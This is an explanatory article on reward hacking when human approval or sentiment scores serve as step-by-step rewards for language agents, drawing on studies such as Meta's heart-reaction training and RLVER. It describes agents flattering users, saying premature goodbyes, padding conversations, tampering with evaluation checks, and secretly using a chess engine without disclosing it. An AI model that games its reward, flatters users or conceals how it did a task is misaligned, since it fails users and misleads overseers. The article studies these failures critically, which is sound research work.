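# Reward hacking when human approval or sentiment is used as a step-by-step reward for language agents

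## Step rewards, approval signals and reward hacking

A language agent is a language model that completes a task over several steps by calling tools, talking with a user, or both. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores its behaviour, and an algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score, called the reward, can be given once for the finished task or after every step. Step rewards help most with long tasks, where a single reward at the end gives the algorithm little information. One readily available source of step rewards is the person using the agent, who may rate a reply, keep an edit or sound pleased. But an agent can please the user without making progress on the task, and training on the user's approval rewards it for doing so.

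### How reward trains an agent

In an invented example, a user tells a travel-booking agent that they need to be in Lisbon by Thursday evening and cannot spend much. The agent searches fares, asks about luggage, proposes a flight and takes payment. The user replies after each of the agent's turns, and a second model scores the mood of the reply, higher if the user seems pleased and lower if they seem irritated. The company running the agent wants a completed booking that fits the request, but it uses the mood score as the reward because it gets one every turn, while a booking comes only at the end, if at all. Developers have trained real systems on user reactions.

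Each of the agent's turns is a step, and the whole conversation, from the first message until the booking is made or the user leaves, is a trajectory. The model being trained is the policy, which chooses the next step based on everything said and done so far. The same terms apply when a model solves a math problem, except that the steps are lines of reasoning instead of turns.

The algorithm judges a step by its return, the total of the rewards that follow it. If $R_t$ is the reward that arrives after step $t$, the return is

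$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$ a reward counts in full however late it comes. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps later counts for about a third of its value, and at $\gamma = 0$ a step gets credit for its own reward and for nothing afterwards. In a typical set-up the algorithm samples many trajectories, compares the return after each step with the return it would ordinarily expect from that point, and shifts the policy towards the steps that did better than expected. How much of the result each step gets credit for is the problem of credit assignment. Crediting a step with its whole return is the plainest answer. It means that a joke in the agent's second turn gets credit for the user's good mood in the third, fourth and fifth.

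A developer who wants to use both kinds of reward can add them up. The combined objective is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\, S(\tau) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is a trajectory it produces, and $T$ is the number of steps in that trajectory. $S(\tau)$ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the step rewards relative to success. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many attempts. The formula omits the discount by setting $\gamma$ to 1. In the booking example, $S$ records whether the user ended up with a suitable ticket, and $r_t$ is the mood score after turn $t$. The company cares only about $S$ and adds the second term just to make learning easier. But the algorithm maximizes the sum, so a gain in the second term counts as much as an equal gain in the first.

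### The original case for rewarding steps

Setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves a pure outcome reward. Where a program can check the result against a known answer or a test, the outcome reward is a verifiable reward, and its great advantage is that it doesn't depend on human taste. Its weakness is that it is sparse. Suppose the booking agent talks for thirty turns and the user leaves without a ticket. The zero at the end does not show whether the search, the choice of flight or the payment went wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of learned scorers, give this as a main reason for wanting denser rewards: a check at the end of a long chain of reasoning reveals too little about the middle steps, and many tasks have no known answer to check against. A process reward, given for a single step, addresses both problems. A model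 that learns to give such rewards is a process reward model, or PRM.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used grade-school word problems and a model of 70 billion parameters. For their process reward model (PRM), the researchers showed human annotators a problem, a reference solution and the model's attempt, and asked for the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move that the solver would have to undo to reach the answer. They labelled that step and all later ones incorrect, and all earlier ones correct. This gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 attempted solutions.

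A model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of problems wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate solutions written by people. But among solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model contained at least one bad step, against 11.4% for the imitation-trained model. In one, the answer-trained model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still got the right number of masks. When learned scorers helped pick the best of 96 attempts, this rate fell to 12.4% for the answer-trained model, while the best fully process-based method reached 3.8%. The human raters disagreed considerably. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both raters had to object and 22.8% if one objection were enough, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

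Lightman and colleagues made the case again in 2023 on the harder problems of the MATH dataset, with a larger collection of human step labels called PRM800K. They used the resulting PRM to choose among finished solutions, which is a less demanding test than training a policy against it, because a policy that is not being trained cannot adapt to the PRM's mistakes. The models in both papers are now obsolete, and later evidence is less favourable. According to Liu and colleagues, PRMs still tend to do well at selecting or searching among solutions, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear because outcome rewards sometimes beat them and noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

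Uesato and colleagues also made an argument about safety. An assistant optimised for a user's total satisfaction over many interactions could gain by nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead evaluates each action separately, and each action is credited only with its own evaluation, training does not reward an action for changing the user's later preferences. The argument holds only if later rewards are kept out of a step's credit. Uesato and colleagues met this condition in their own PRM experiments by treating every step as a separate episode. The combined objective above does not meet it, because it adds up the mood scores, so a turn that makes the user easier to please for the rest of the conversation is credited with the higher scores that follow.

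### Correct, promising or liked

The term "process reward" refers to when a reward arrives, not what it measures, and is used for three quite different quantities. All three are proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what the designer wants.

A judgement of correctness records whether a step is right in itself. The annotators who looked for the first major mistake made this kind of judgement. A forecast of success estimates how likely the task is to end well from that step. Developers commonly produce it by letting a model continue from the step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer, so the forecast depends on the model as well as on the step. A sign of approval records that a person liked the step. It can be a rating, a reaction, an edit that the person kept or, for a sentiment signal, the emotion in what they wrote next.

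In mathematics, whether a step is correct is closely related to how likely the final answer is to be right, which may be why people so often treat the two as the same. Uesato and colleagues trained a scorer only to forecast whether the final answer would be right, and found that its step-by-step predictions agreed with human labels of correctness 85% of the time, but with the outcomes it had learned from only 77% of the time. They explained that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They also warned that the result might not hold outside mathematics, because in mathematics bad steps seldom lead to good answers. Even in mathematics the two can differ, since a step can be logically correct without bringing the solution any closer.

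The gap is wider for agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which proposes replacing learned step scorers with programmed checks, notes that the correctness of a single action in an agent's task is often unclear, so PRMs for agents have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. A step score labelled "correct" is then a prediction of the outcome. Approval is even further from measuring correctness. Here are four turns the booking agent might take, with how each proxy would plausibly change.

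| The agent's turn | Is it correct? | Chance of a suitable booking | User's mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that the fare the user wanted has sold out | Yes | Rises, as the search turns to fares that exist | Falls |
| Explains the airline's rules on pets to a user who has none | Yes | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Misstates the refund rules, after which the user agrees to pay | No | Rises | Rises |
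| Compliments the user on choosing Lisbon | Nothing to check | Unchanged | Rises |

No two columns agree in every row. The sold-out fare matters most for what follows, because there the mood score penalises the turn most necessary for the task. A PRM trained on signs of approval has the same problem. It predicts whether a person would like the step, and its prediction errors add to the gap between approval and task success.

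These differences also limit which findings carry over from the mathematical literature. Where step scorers make reasoning sounder, their scores are judgements of correctness, or forecasts that happen to resemble such judgements. Those findings therefore don't support rewarding an agent when its user is cheerful.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking is gaining reward in ways that do not serve the designer's goal. If the booking agent learns to chat pleasantly about Lisbon but never reaches the payment page, it has hacked its reward, because its mood scores are high while $S$ is zero. Being courteous while completing a booking is not reward hacking, even though it raises the same scores, and neither is failing to find a flight despite trying.

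Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set the idea out formally. Write $r^{*}(x,y)$ for the true worth of an output $y$ in a situation $x$, and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ for the proxy that training uses. Their "proxy gap" is the difference,

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y),$$

and reward hacking occurs when optimisation steadily moves the policy towards outputs with high $\tilde{r}$ at the cost of $r^{*}$. They also cite a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, on which true performance must actually fall. For step rewards the wider sense is more useful. An agent that pads a successful booking with pleasantries has collected reward for nothing, and the company would want to know about it even though the user got the ticket.

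Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between a proxy reward and what people care about to compression. A proxy reduces many things people value to one number, so very different behaviours can get the same score. For example, a user delighted by a cheap direct flight and a user delighted by a compliment may write the same happy sentence and so produce the same mood score. Training then tends to favour whichever behaviour is easier to produce. The surface habits that the survey lists as typical results include wordiness, inflated politeness and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

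Over-optimisation means training a policy past the point where its true performance starts to fall. Early in training, a higher proxy score usually does reflect better work. For example, an agent that stops irritating its users probably books more flights. As training continues, the policy moves towards unusual behaviour that the people or models behind the score rarely or never saw, and there the score stops tracking quality. True performance levels off and then drops, but a developer who watches only the reward curve will not see this because the proxy score keeps rising.

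### How often current agents cheat

Outcome rewards also have a proxy gap. In practice, $S$ is a measurement, such as a confirmation record in a database, and an agent that can write to the database could create the record without buying a ticket. Most of the reward hacking that researchers have measured in current agents is of this kind.

The most recent figures come from Gray Swan (2026), an AI safety and security company that launched a public tracker of model risks on 1 December. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents exploit weaknesses in an objective or evaluation to get a favourable result without completing the intended task. According to the launch statement, the lowest rates ranged from 0.7% to 9.5%, all from OpenAI and Anthropic models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra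 across 25 scenarios and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports much higher rates for other developers' models, including 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero because agents encounter opportunities to exploit such weaknesses many times a day in ordinary work.

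These numbers measure cheating on task checks, not how readily an agent will flatter, placate or mislead a person to win a better rating. A low rate on the benchmark is no evidence that an agent will avoid manipulating people in these ways. An agent could never cheat on a check and still have learned to keep its users happy at the expense of handling their bookings well.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. A separate suite, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tool tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the evaluation function, and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. Wording can matter more than the choice of model. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a test was about its ability to play chess, and the model consulted a chess engine without disclosing it in 20 of 20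 games. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability", asking the model to rely on its own thinking, and the model used an engine in 0 of 5 games. Five games is a very small sample, but the result fits a finding by Thaman, quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), that in 72% of reward-hacking episodes the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often one that framed the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

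## How approval and sentiment become rewards for single steps

To reward an agent for pleasing its users, a developer chooses a signal of approval, attaches it to a particular turn, trains a model to predict it for turns that drew no reaction, and uses the prediction as the reward in training. Some systems skip the predictor and use the signal directly. At every stage, the score reflects what the user wanted less accurately. Nearly all the evidence comes from chat, where the model makes no tool calls and often has no task to complete.

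### From a reaction to a reward

A heart or thumbs-up clearly shows approval, but few users click one. Their follow-up messages are far more plentiful but harder to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real chatbot conversations. In WildChat, a collection of everyday use, 85 of the 86 messages they labelled from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback on the previous reply. Most of it was negative, with users rephrasing a request, pointing out an error or asking for missing detail. Praise was rare and a poor guide to quality. Users tended to praise the model when it complied with an improper request. In logs from a site for comparing models, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get round safety rules, so rewarding praise there would partly reward the model for complying with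 them. The researchers also found that training a model towards praised replies and away from criticised ones can make it worse.

The designer must then decide which turn the signal belongs to. A user who presses the rating button under one message may be thanking the assistant for the whole conversation. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, that feedback at the end of a long exchange may reflect the last reply, earlier replies or the user's own prompts. A sentiment signal is even more ambiguous. The simplest convention is to score the turn just before the user's message, but this can penalize the wrong turn. If the booking agent has asked about luggage three times, the user may lose patience just as it finally does something useful.

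In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a framework for training agents while people use them, a judging model converts whatever follows an action into a reward, including the user's reply, a tool's output or a change on the screen. A repeated question or a correction can therefore count against the step before it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has done this kind of training in production, using its customers' reactions.

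Because most turns draw no usable reaction, the developer fills the gaps by training a PRM to predict approval. Its training labels lump very different cases together. With a heart button, "no heart" covers a wrong answer, a correct answer that the user read and moved on from, and a user who has never noticed the button. When feedback comes as ordinary text, a program first has to recognise it. Liu, Zhang and Choi gave this job to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of all the messages that contained feedback. A current model would probably do better, though even the human annotators sometimes disagreed.

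A predictor of approval that ranks finished replies well may still make a poor reward. It can rank them using anything that tends to accompany approval, such as exclamation marks. But a policy trained on that reward can add exclamation marks to any reply, even one that lacks whatever pleased users in the original replies.

### Early dialogue systems

Researchers tried this approach well before current language models existed. In *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, Shi and Yu (2018) labelled the caller's sentiment in 517 turns from 50 recorded calls to an automated bus-information service. They found 254 neutral turns, 253 negative and only 10 positive. They trained a classifier on the sound of the caller's voice, the words and the course of the call. It reached an F1 score of 0.686, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses.

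For reinforcement learning they built a simulated caller and gave it sentiment sampled from the real calls. The ordinary reward was 20 for success, −10 for failure and −1 for each extra turn. On turns where the sampled call showed signs of feeling, the new reward replaced the −1 with

$$r_t = -5\,P_{\text{neg}} - P_{\text{neu}} + 10\,P_{\text{pos}},$$

where the three terms are the classifier's probabilities that the caller was negative, neutral or positive. The best version also penalised repeated questions and interruptions. It raised the final success rate from 92.4% to 94.3% and shortened the calls.

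Several conditions help explain why this step-by-step sentiment reward succeeded. The system could take only five actions, all questions or answers about buses, so it could not flatter anyone. In the simulation, "sentiment" came from interruptions, repetitions, button presses and restarts, which are close to direct evidence that the call was going badly. The reward for success also remained large. A language agent that can write anything has many more ways to improve a caller's mood.

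Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, moved to open-ended chat, with no task at all. They collected about 46,000 exchanges between people and a range of chatbots, and invited users to vote replies up or down. From 30 candidate signals they kept those that were higher for replies with upvotes, and combined them with these weights:

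| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of the user's reply | 0.10 |
| Laughter in the user's reply | 0.10 |
| Sentiment of the bot's own message | 0.10 |
| Questions asked by the bot | 0.10 |
| Similarity of meaning between user and bot | 0.15 |
| Word overlap between user and bot | 0.15 |
| Avoiding repetition across the conversation | 0.15 |
| Avoiding repetition within a message | 0.15 |

The sentiment scores came from a model that predicts which emojis go with a text, and the laughter score counted strings such as "ha" and "lol". The bot can raise several of these signals on its own. For example, it can earn the reward for bot sentiment by writing a cheerful message, whether or not the user enjoys it.

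The researchers trained new bots on the stored conversations and had 80 people chat with them. A bot trained with plain Q-learning, a standard algorithm, exploited the reward for questions by asking only questions, all of the maximum length. Bots that were penalized for straying from ordinary language did much better, and one of them drew distinctly more positive sentiment and laughter than the original chatbot. Yet people rated that bot's conversation worse, giving it a total of 11.3 across five seven-point scales, compared with 16.0 for the original. Jaques and colleagues suspected that the small dataset had made the trained bots repetitive, so the reward may not be the only cause of the low ratings.

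A bot trained only on the manual votes did not win more votes than the others. Although the instructions asked users to vote, they voted too rarely to give a useful training signal. The choice was then between a clear signal that was too sparse and dense signals that were easy to trigger. Five years later, Meta addressed this by collecting clear reactions from a very large number of users and training a predictor on them.

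### Meta's heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart. Han and colleagues chose this signal because it was easy to interpret, available in large numbers and associated with users returning. New users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of the chatbot's messages on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The figure for a thumbs-up was 5%. These criteria concern satisfaction and retention, not whether the chatbot's answers were right.

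About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. The researchers assembled one million training examples and over-represented messages with hearts so that they made up 10%. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation history, the user's latest message, the reply and a label showing whether the reply received a heart. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on these examples to estimate the probability of a heart, which they called P[Love]. The model ranked a message with a heart above one without about 85% of the time.

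In a more demanding test, the researchers checked whether the predictor could forecast the behaviour of live users. They took ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, and averaged the predictor's scores for each on the same 10,000 prompts. The averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often real users gave hearts to those versions. Meta could therefore tell with some confidence, before a release, whether a new version would draw more hearts.

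The predictor was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and the researchers considered it useful mainly for tone. It sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals because people seldom react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the model wrote several replies, a scorer picked the best, and training moved the model towards it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness scorer and 0.3 on a safety scorer, and both scorers were trained on expert judgements. The weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least one million prompts from live users.

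| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the gains are small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million prompts to about 1,100 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The larger gain is much more certain than the smaller one, whose 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to nearly 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while one user can leave many hearts.

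The helpfulness score fell in both versions trained on hearts, by 16% in the more aggressive one, while hearts increased. The score is a model's prediction of what expert annotators would prefer, so it does not directly measure whether users got what they needed, but it is the study's best available check on quality. The tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

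The oddest change was that the aggressive version said "bye" nearly four times as often as the baseline. When a user greeted the chatbot, one trained version replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. In another conversation, the aggressive version answered repeated gibberish with one goodbye after another. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

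Farewells earned reward because users often give a heart as they end a conversation that went well, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both the "bye" and the heart came from the user being satisfied and ready to leave, but the predictor learned only that the two occurred together. Training then produced farewells even when users were not satisfied or ready to leave.

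Scoring single messages made this easier. A goodbye in the middle of a conversation may keep the user from getting the answer they came for, but P[Love] scored only the current reply, so that later loss did not lower the goodbye's score. The live measure, hearts per message, had a related weakness. If people mostly give a heart at the end of a conversation, shorter conversations would raise the rate without pleasing anyone more. This could explain some of the increase, alongside the warmer tone.

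Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking only in the aggressive version and recommended trying several weights to find one that avoids it. But the use of "bye" had already almost tripled at a weight of 0.1. The lower weight kept the habit from becoming conspicuous but did not remove the incentive for it.

### Simulated users with emotion scores

A model playing the user can report a mood after every turn, so reactions are no longer scarce. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used such a simulator for training. Each simulated user had a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator reasoned about how the user would feel, updated an emotion score between 0 and 100, and wrote the next message to match that mood.

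Although the score changed every turn, the main experiments in *RLVER* used only its final value, divided by 100, as the reward for the whole dialogue. This makes it an outcome reward based on sentiment. *RLVER* calls the reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives it by explicit reasoning from the user's profile and the conversation. Unlike a verifiable reward in mathematics or coding, however, it has no outside check and depends on the simulator's own estimate of the user's mood.

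Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations from 13.3 to 79.2. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and the test by default, so part of the gain may reflect skill at pleasing that simulator. On everyday small talk, the score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1. The trained model's style moved from offering solutions to expressing empathy, with much more frequent praise and deep empathy, while advice stayed rare.

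Wang and colleagues argue that the model learned real empathy instead of reward hacking, and point out that its replies did not simply get longer. This rules out padding but not flattery, which would also show up as more praise and a happier simulated user. The shift towards empathy may be right for someone who wants comfort. But a sympathetic agent that rarely proposes anything would fail someone who needs to reach Lisbon by Thursday, and the emotion score might not reflect this failure.

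A simulated user's emotion score can fall when a model's agreement makes the user angrier. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) describes a conversation in which a model trained with the *RLVER* method endorsed a user's hostile view of a conflict. The user's emotion score fell to 10, whereas it finished at 45 with the untrained model and reached 98 with the paper's own method. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate a competing method.

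Later systems turned the emotion scores into true step rewards. The obvious way is to reward each turn with the user's current mood, but this credits the wrong turns. Suppose a user's mood rises from 30 to 70 after an excellent reply, then slips to 65 after a careless one. The careless reply earns 65, more than a good reply would earn with a user who had started out miserable. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, avoid this by rewarding the change. A judging model tracks three unmet needs, $x$, $y$ and $z$, for understanding, comfort and encouragement to act. The reward is the reduction in their combined distance from zero:

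$$r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t, \qquad \phi_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}.$$

In the example above, the careless reply would now get a negative reward. The method also credits each turn with later improvements, because a good question may help only several turns afterwards. It raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 15.7 to 58.2 on the benchmark from which the researchers had built the training environment. A standard method that gave each dialogue a single score reached 28.2. On a separate test of emotional intelligence, the same model gained only 1.3 points. Zhang and colleagues say a key limitation is that the method relies on dense feedback from the environment, which real conversations seldom provide.

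Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, track two quantities: how upset the user is, $a$, and how willing the user is to trust and engage with the model, $b$. Both run from 0 to 100, and a turn's reward is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{-\Delta a_t}{100} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\Delta b_t}{100},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change since the previous turn. On their scale, 0 means that the user ends the conversation as they began it. An 8-billion-parameter model started at −22.4 and reached −4.9 with a reward only for the end of the dialogue. Adding the step rewards directly brought it to +10.0. Subtracting each dialogue's average step reward first, so that the step rewards only shifted credit between turns of the same dialogue, brought it to +22.4.

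The study also shows how much a simulated mood depends on which model plays the user. Qwen3-Max ranked third of 15 models when it played the user, but eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second when it played the user and tenth when Qwen3-Max did. With these self-assessments removed, the two simulators agreed closely with each other, and somewhat less closely with more than 4,000 human comparisons. The two models that people ranked highest, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, came fourth and eighth under Qwen3-Max. The trained model's score fell from +22.4 to +16.6 when a simulator it had not trained with played the user.

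All 15 models scored below zero in conversations where they had to keep a boundary under pressure from the user. The trained 8-billion-parameter model improved from −21.4 to +0.2 in these conversations. Zhu and colleagues designed them to reward a firm but warm refusal. However, the score is based only on the user's distress and trust, so in principle the model could raise it by conceding instead of explaining its refusal tactfully.

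*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves further from using raw mood as the reward. A trained model writes scoring criteria for each turn. The criteria prioritize comfort early in a distressing conversation, understanding once the user begins to explain the conflict, and practical help when the user asks what to do next. The resulting score can reward advice when it is due, but its accuracy depends on how well the criteria identify that moment.

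### What a reaction leaves out

An agent that uses tools does much of its work where the user cannot see it. The booking agent may search twelve airlines, apply the wrong date filter, notice the mistake and search again before it writes to the user. The user's reaction to that message then gives all of those steps one score. The user cannot tell a lucky search from a careful one if both produce the same message, and a confident summary can hide the fact that the agent never searched. *OpenClaw-RL* addresses part of this problem by using tool outputs as evidence, but those outputs are a separate source of information from the user's approval.

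Users also react before the consequences appear. Someone who gives the agent a heart for finding a cheap fare may discover at the airport that the fare excludes luggage, after the turn that omitted this fact has already been rewarded. Meta's researchers found that users gave hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct. This may partly explain why the predictor was weak on accuracy, because a convincing error and a true answer can look alike when the user reacts.

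Most users do not react. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, about one in 33 booking conversations with thirty agent turns would receive a heart. Everything else the agent learns about approval would come from the predictor's predictions, which are based on the minority of users who press hearts and the kinds of conversation where they press them.

More accurate prediction would help with scarcity, but it would not make approval a good target. A perfect forecaster of reactions would still score the compliment about Lisbon above the news that the fare had sold out, because people would react better to the compliment. Meta's correlation of 0.95 came from versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to raise the predictor's score. When Meta trained the chatbot to raise that score, hearts rose as the predictor had forecast, but helpfulness fell. A developer who checks a predictor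 only against later reactions would count both the correlation and the rise in hearts as successes. To find the problem, the developer needs a separate measure of what the user received, such as whether the ticket was suitable.

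## Why adding up step rewards favours unnecessary steps

If most steps earn a positive score and training adds up the scores, an agent can raise its total by taking more steps, without flattering the user or fooling the scorer. This incentive comes from adding the scores, so it remains even when every score accurately reflects how the user felt.

Suppose the booking agent's user is mildly content throughout, and the mood model scores every turn at 0.5. In attempt A, the agent finds a flight, confirms the details and takes payment in three turns. In attempt B, it chats about Lisbon for eight turns and the user leaves without a ticket. In attempt C, it chats for five turns and then books the flight in three more. A successful booking adds 1 to the total reward, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the step rewards.

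| | A: books in 3 turns | B: chats for 8 turns, no booking | C: chats for 5 turns, then books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of step rewards | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Reward for success | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total at $\lambda = 1$ | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Total at $\lambda = 0.4$ | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Total at $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.15 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Attempt B beats attempt A when $4\lambda > 1 + 1.5\lambda$, or $\lambda > 0.4$. A lower weight reduces the reward for failing, but a long enough failure can still beat A. At $\lambda = 0.1$, an attempt without a booking does so once it lasts 24 turns. Attempt C beats A at every positive weight, so even if a developer sets $\lambda$ low enough that the agent still makes the booking, the reward favours delaying it. With real users, delay also makes failure more likely, because some will give up.

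Discounting later rewards weakens the incentive to add unnecessary steps. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent earns 1.5 if it completes the booking on this turn. If it chats now and books on the next turn, it earns $0.5 + 1.5\gamma$, which is more whenever $\gamma$ is above two-thirds. A developer could set $\gamma$ below two-thirds, but a booking ten turns away would then count for less than 2% of its value, and the agent would learn very little from it.

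Adding up scores favours extra steps only if the scores are mostly positive. If most turns scored below zero, the total would favour short conversations, including ones in which the agent gives up. Chat users' written feedback is mostly negative, so a raw sentiment score could have this effect. But many scorers cannot give negative scores. Meta's P[Love] is a probability, simulated users report emotion on a scale from 0 to 100, and a typical PRM gives each step a number between 0 and 1. On such scales, even a turn that the user disliked adds to the total.

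### Positive circuits

By the late 1990s, researchers had described agents that could go round in loops to collect programmed rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone connected this problem to rewards given by people. They re-examined the records of 46 trainers who had taught agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a steep hill by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. Forty-five had given more reward than punishment overall, and one had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game had given more reward than punishment.

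Knox and Stone called this danger the "positive circuits" problem. A circuit is a series of actions that returns the agent to where it started, such as walking round a room. If the rewards in a circuit add up to more than zero, the agent can collect them again on every lap, whereas reaching the goal ends the task and stops the rewards. With no discounting, the total reward from endless laps exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. Even at $\gamma = 0.99$, endlessly repeating a circuit that averages 0.5 reward per step is worth $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$, which may be more than the trainer ever gives for reaching the goal.

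To test this, Knox and Stone trained new agents to maximize the human reward predicted by models learned from the 19 trainers in the car task, using a range of discounts. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car failed to reach the hilltop before time ran out. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 models did. The agents often drove well early in training and then got worse. For every model, the predicted human reward was higher at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models, and all five were going round in circuits.

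The original trainers had been teaching an agent that maximised only immediate reward, and they might have behaved differently with one that also counted future rewards. So in a second experiment, 42 people trained a simulated robot to cross a small maze, with the discount factor $\gamma$ set in advance to one of five values. Success fell as $\gamma$ rose. Some trainers adapted by punishing more, and one remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. But 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one circuit whose rewards added up to more than zero, and half of the trainers who had mostly punished the robot had created such a circuit.

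A scorer that rates each turn mainly in isolation can reward the same pleasantry many times. The effect is much the same as rewarding an agent each time it returns to the same point, although a conversation never does so exactly, because the transcript keeps growing.

In a later journal article, *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2015), Knox and Stone let the task continue after the agent reached the goal, so that finishing no longer cut off its rewards. For a booking agent, this would be like moving straight to another customer after each sale. The change reduced the problem and in some cases solved it. The problem returned when they used a learning method that updated nearby situations more often than distant ones, a type of method they expected more complex tasks to require.

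### Approval as a comparison

People give rewards that an agent can easily exploit partly because they don't mean them as something to collect. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering a garden. The participants saw one move at a time and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up the responses along a six-move loop that followed part of the path and returned through the garden. The average total was +1.20, and it was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. A dog that maximised its total reward would have kept walking the loop and never gone into the house.

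Most participants thought that dogs take future treats into account. When asked, 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. Ho and colleagues concluded that people use praise to comment on the action, roughly "that was the right move", and expect the learner to understand it that way. Seventeen of the 39 tended to reward a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. A user who responds warmly to any polite, relevant turn, whether or not it brings the booking closer, would be doing something similar.

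*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that people's feedback also depends on what the learner did before. Participants watched a dog behave badly, passably or well for two rounds. In the third round, they all saw it take the same first step of a passable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, they praised this step mildly when it was an improvement on bad behaviour (an average of +9.8), but criticised it when it followed passable behaviour (−18.3) or good behaviour (−10.8).

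MacGlashan and colleagues therefore modelled feedback with the advantage function,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

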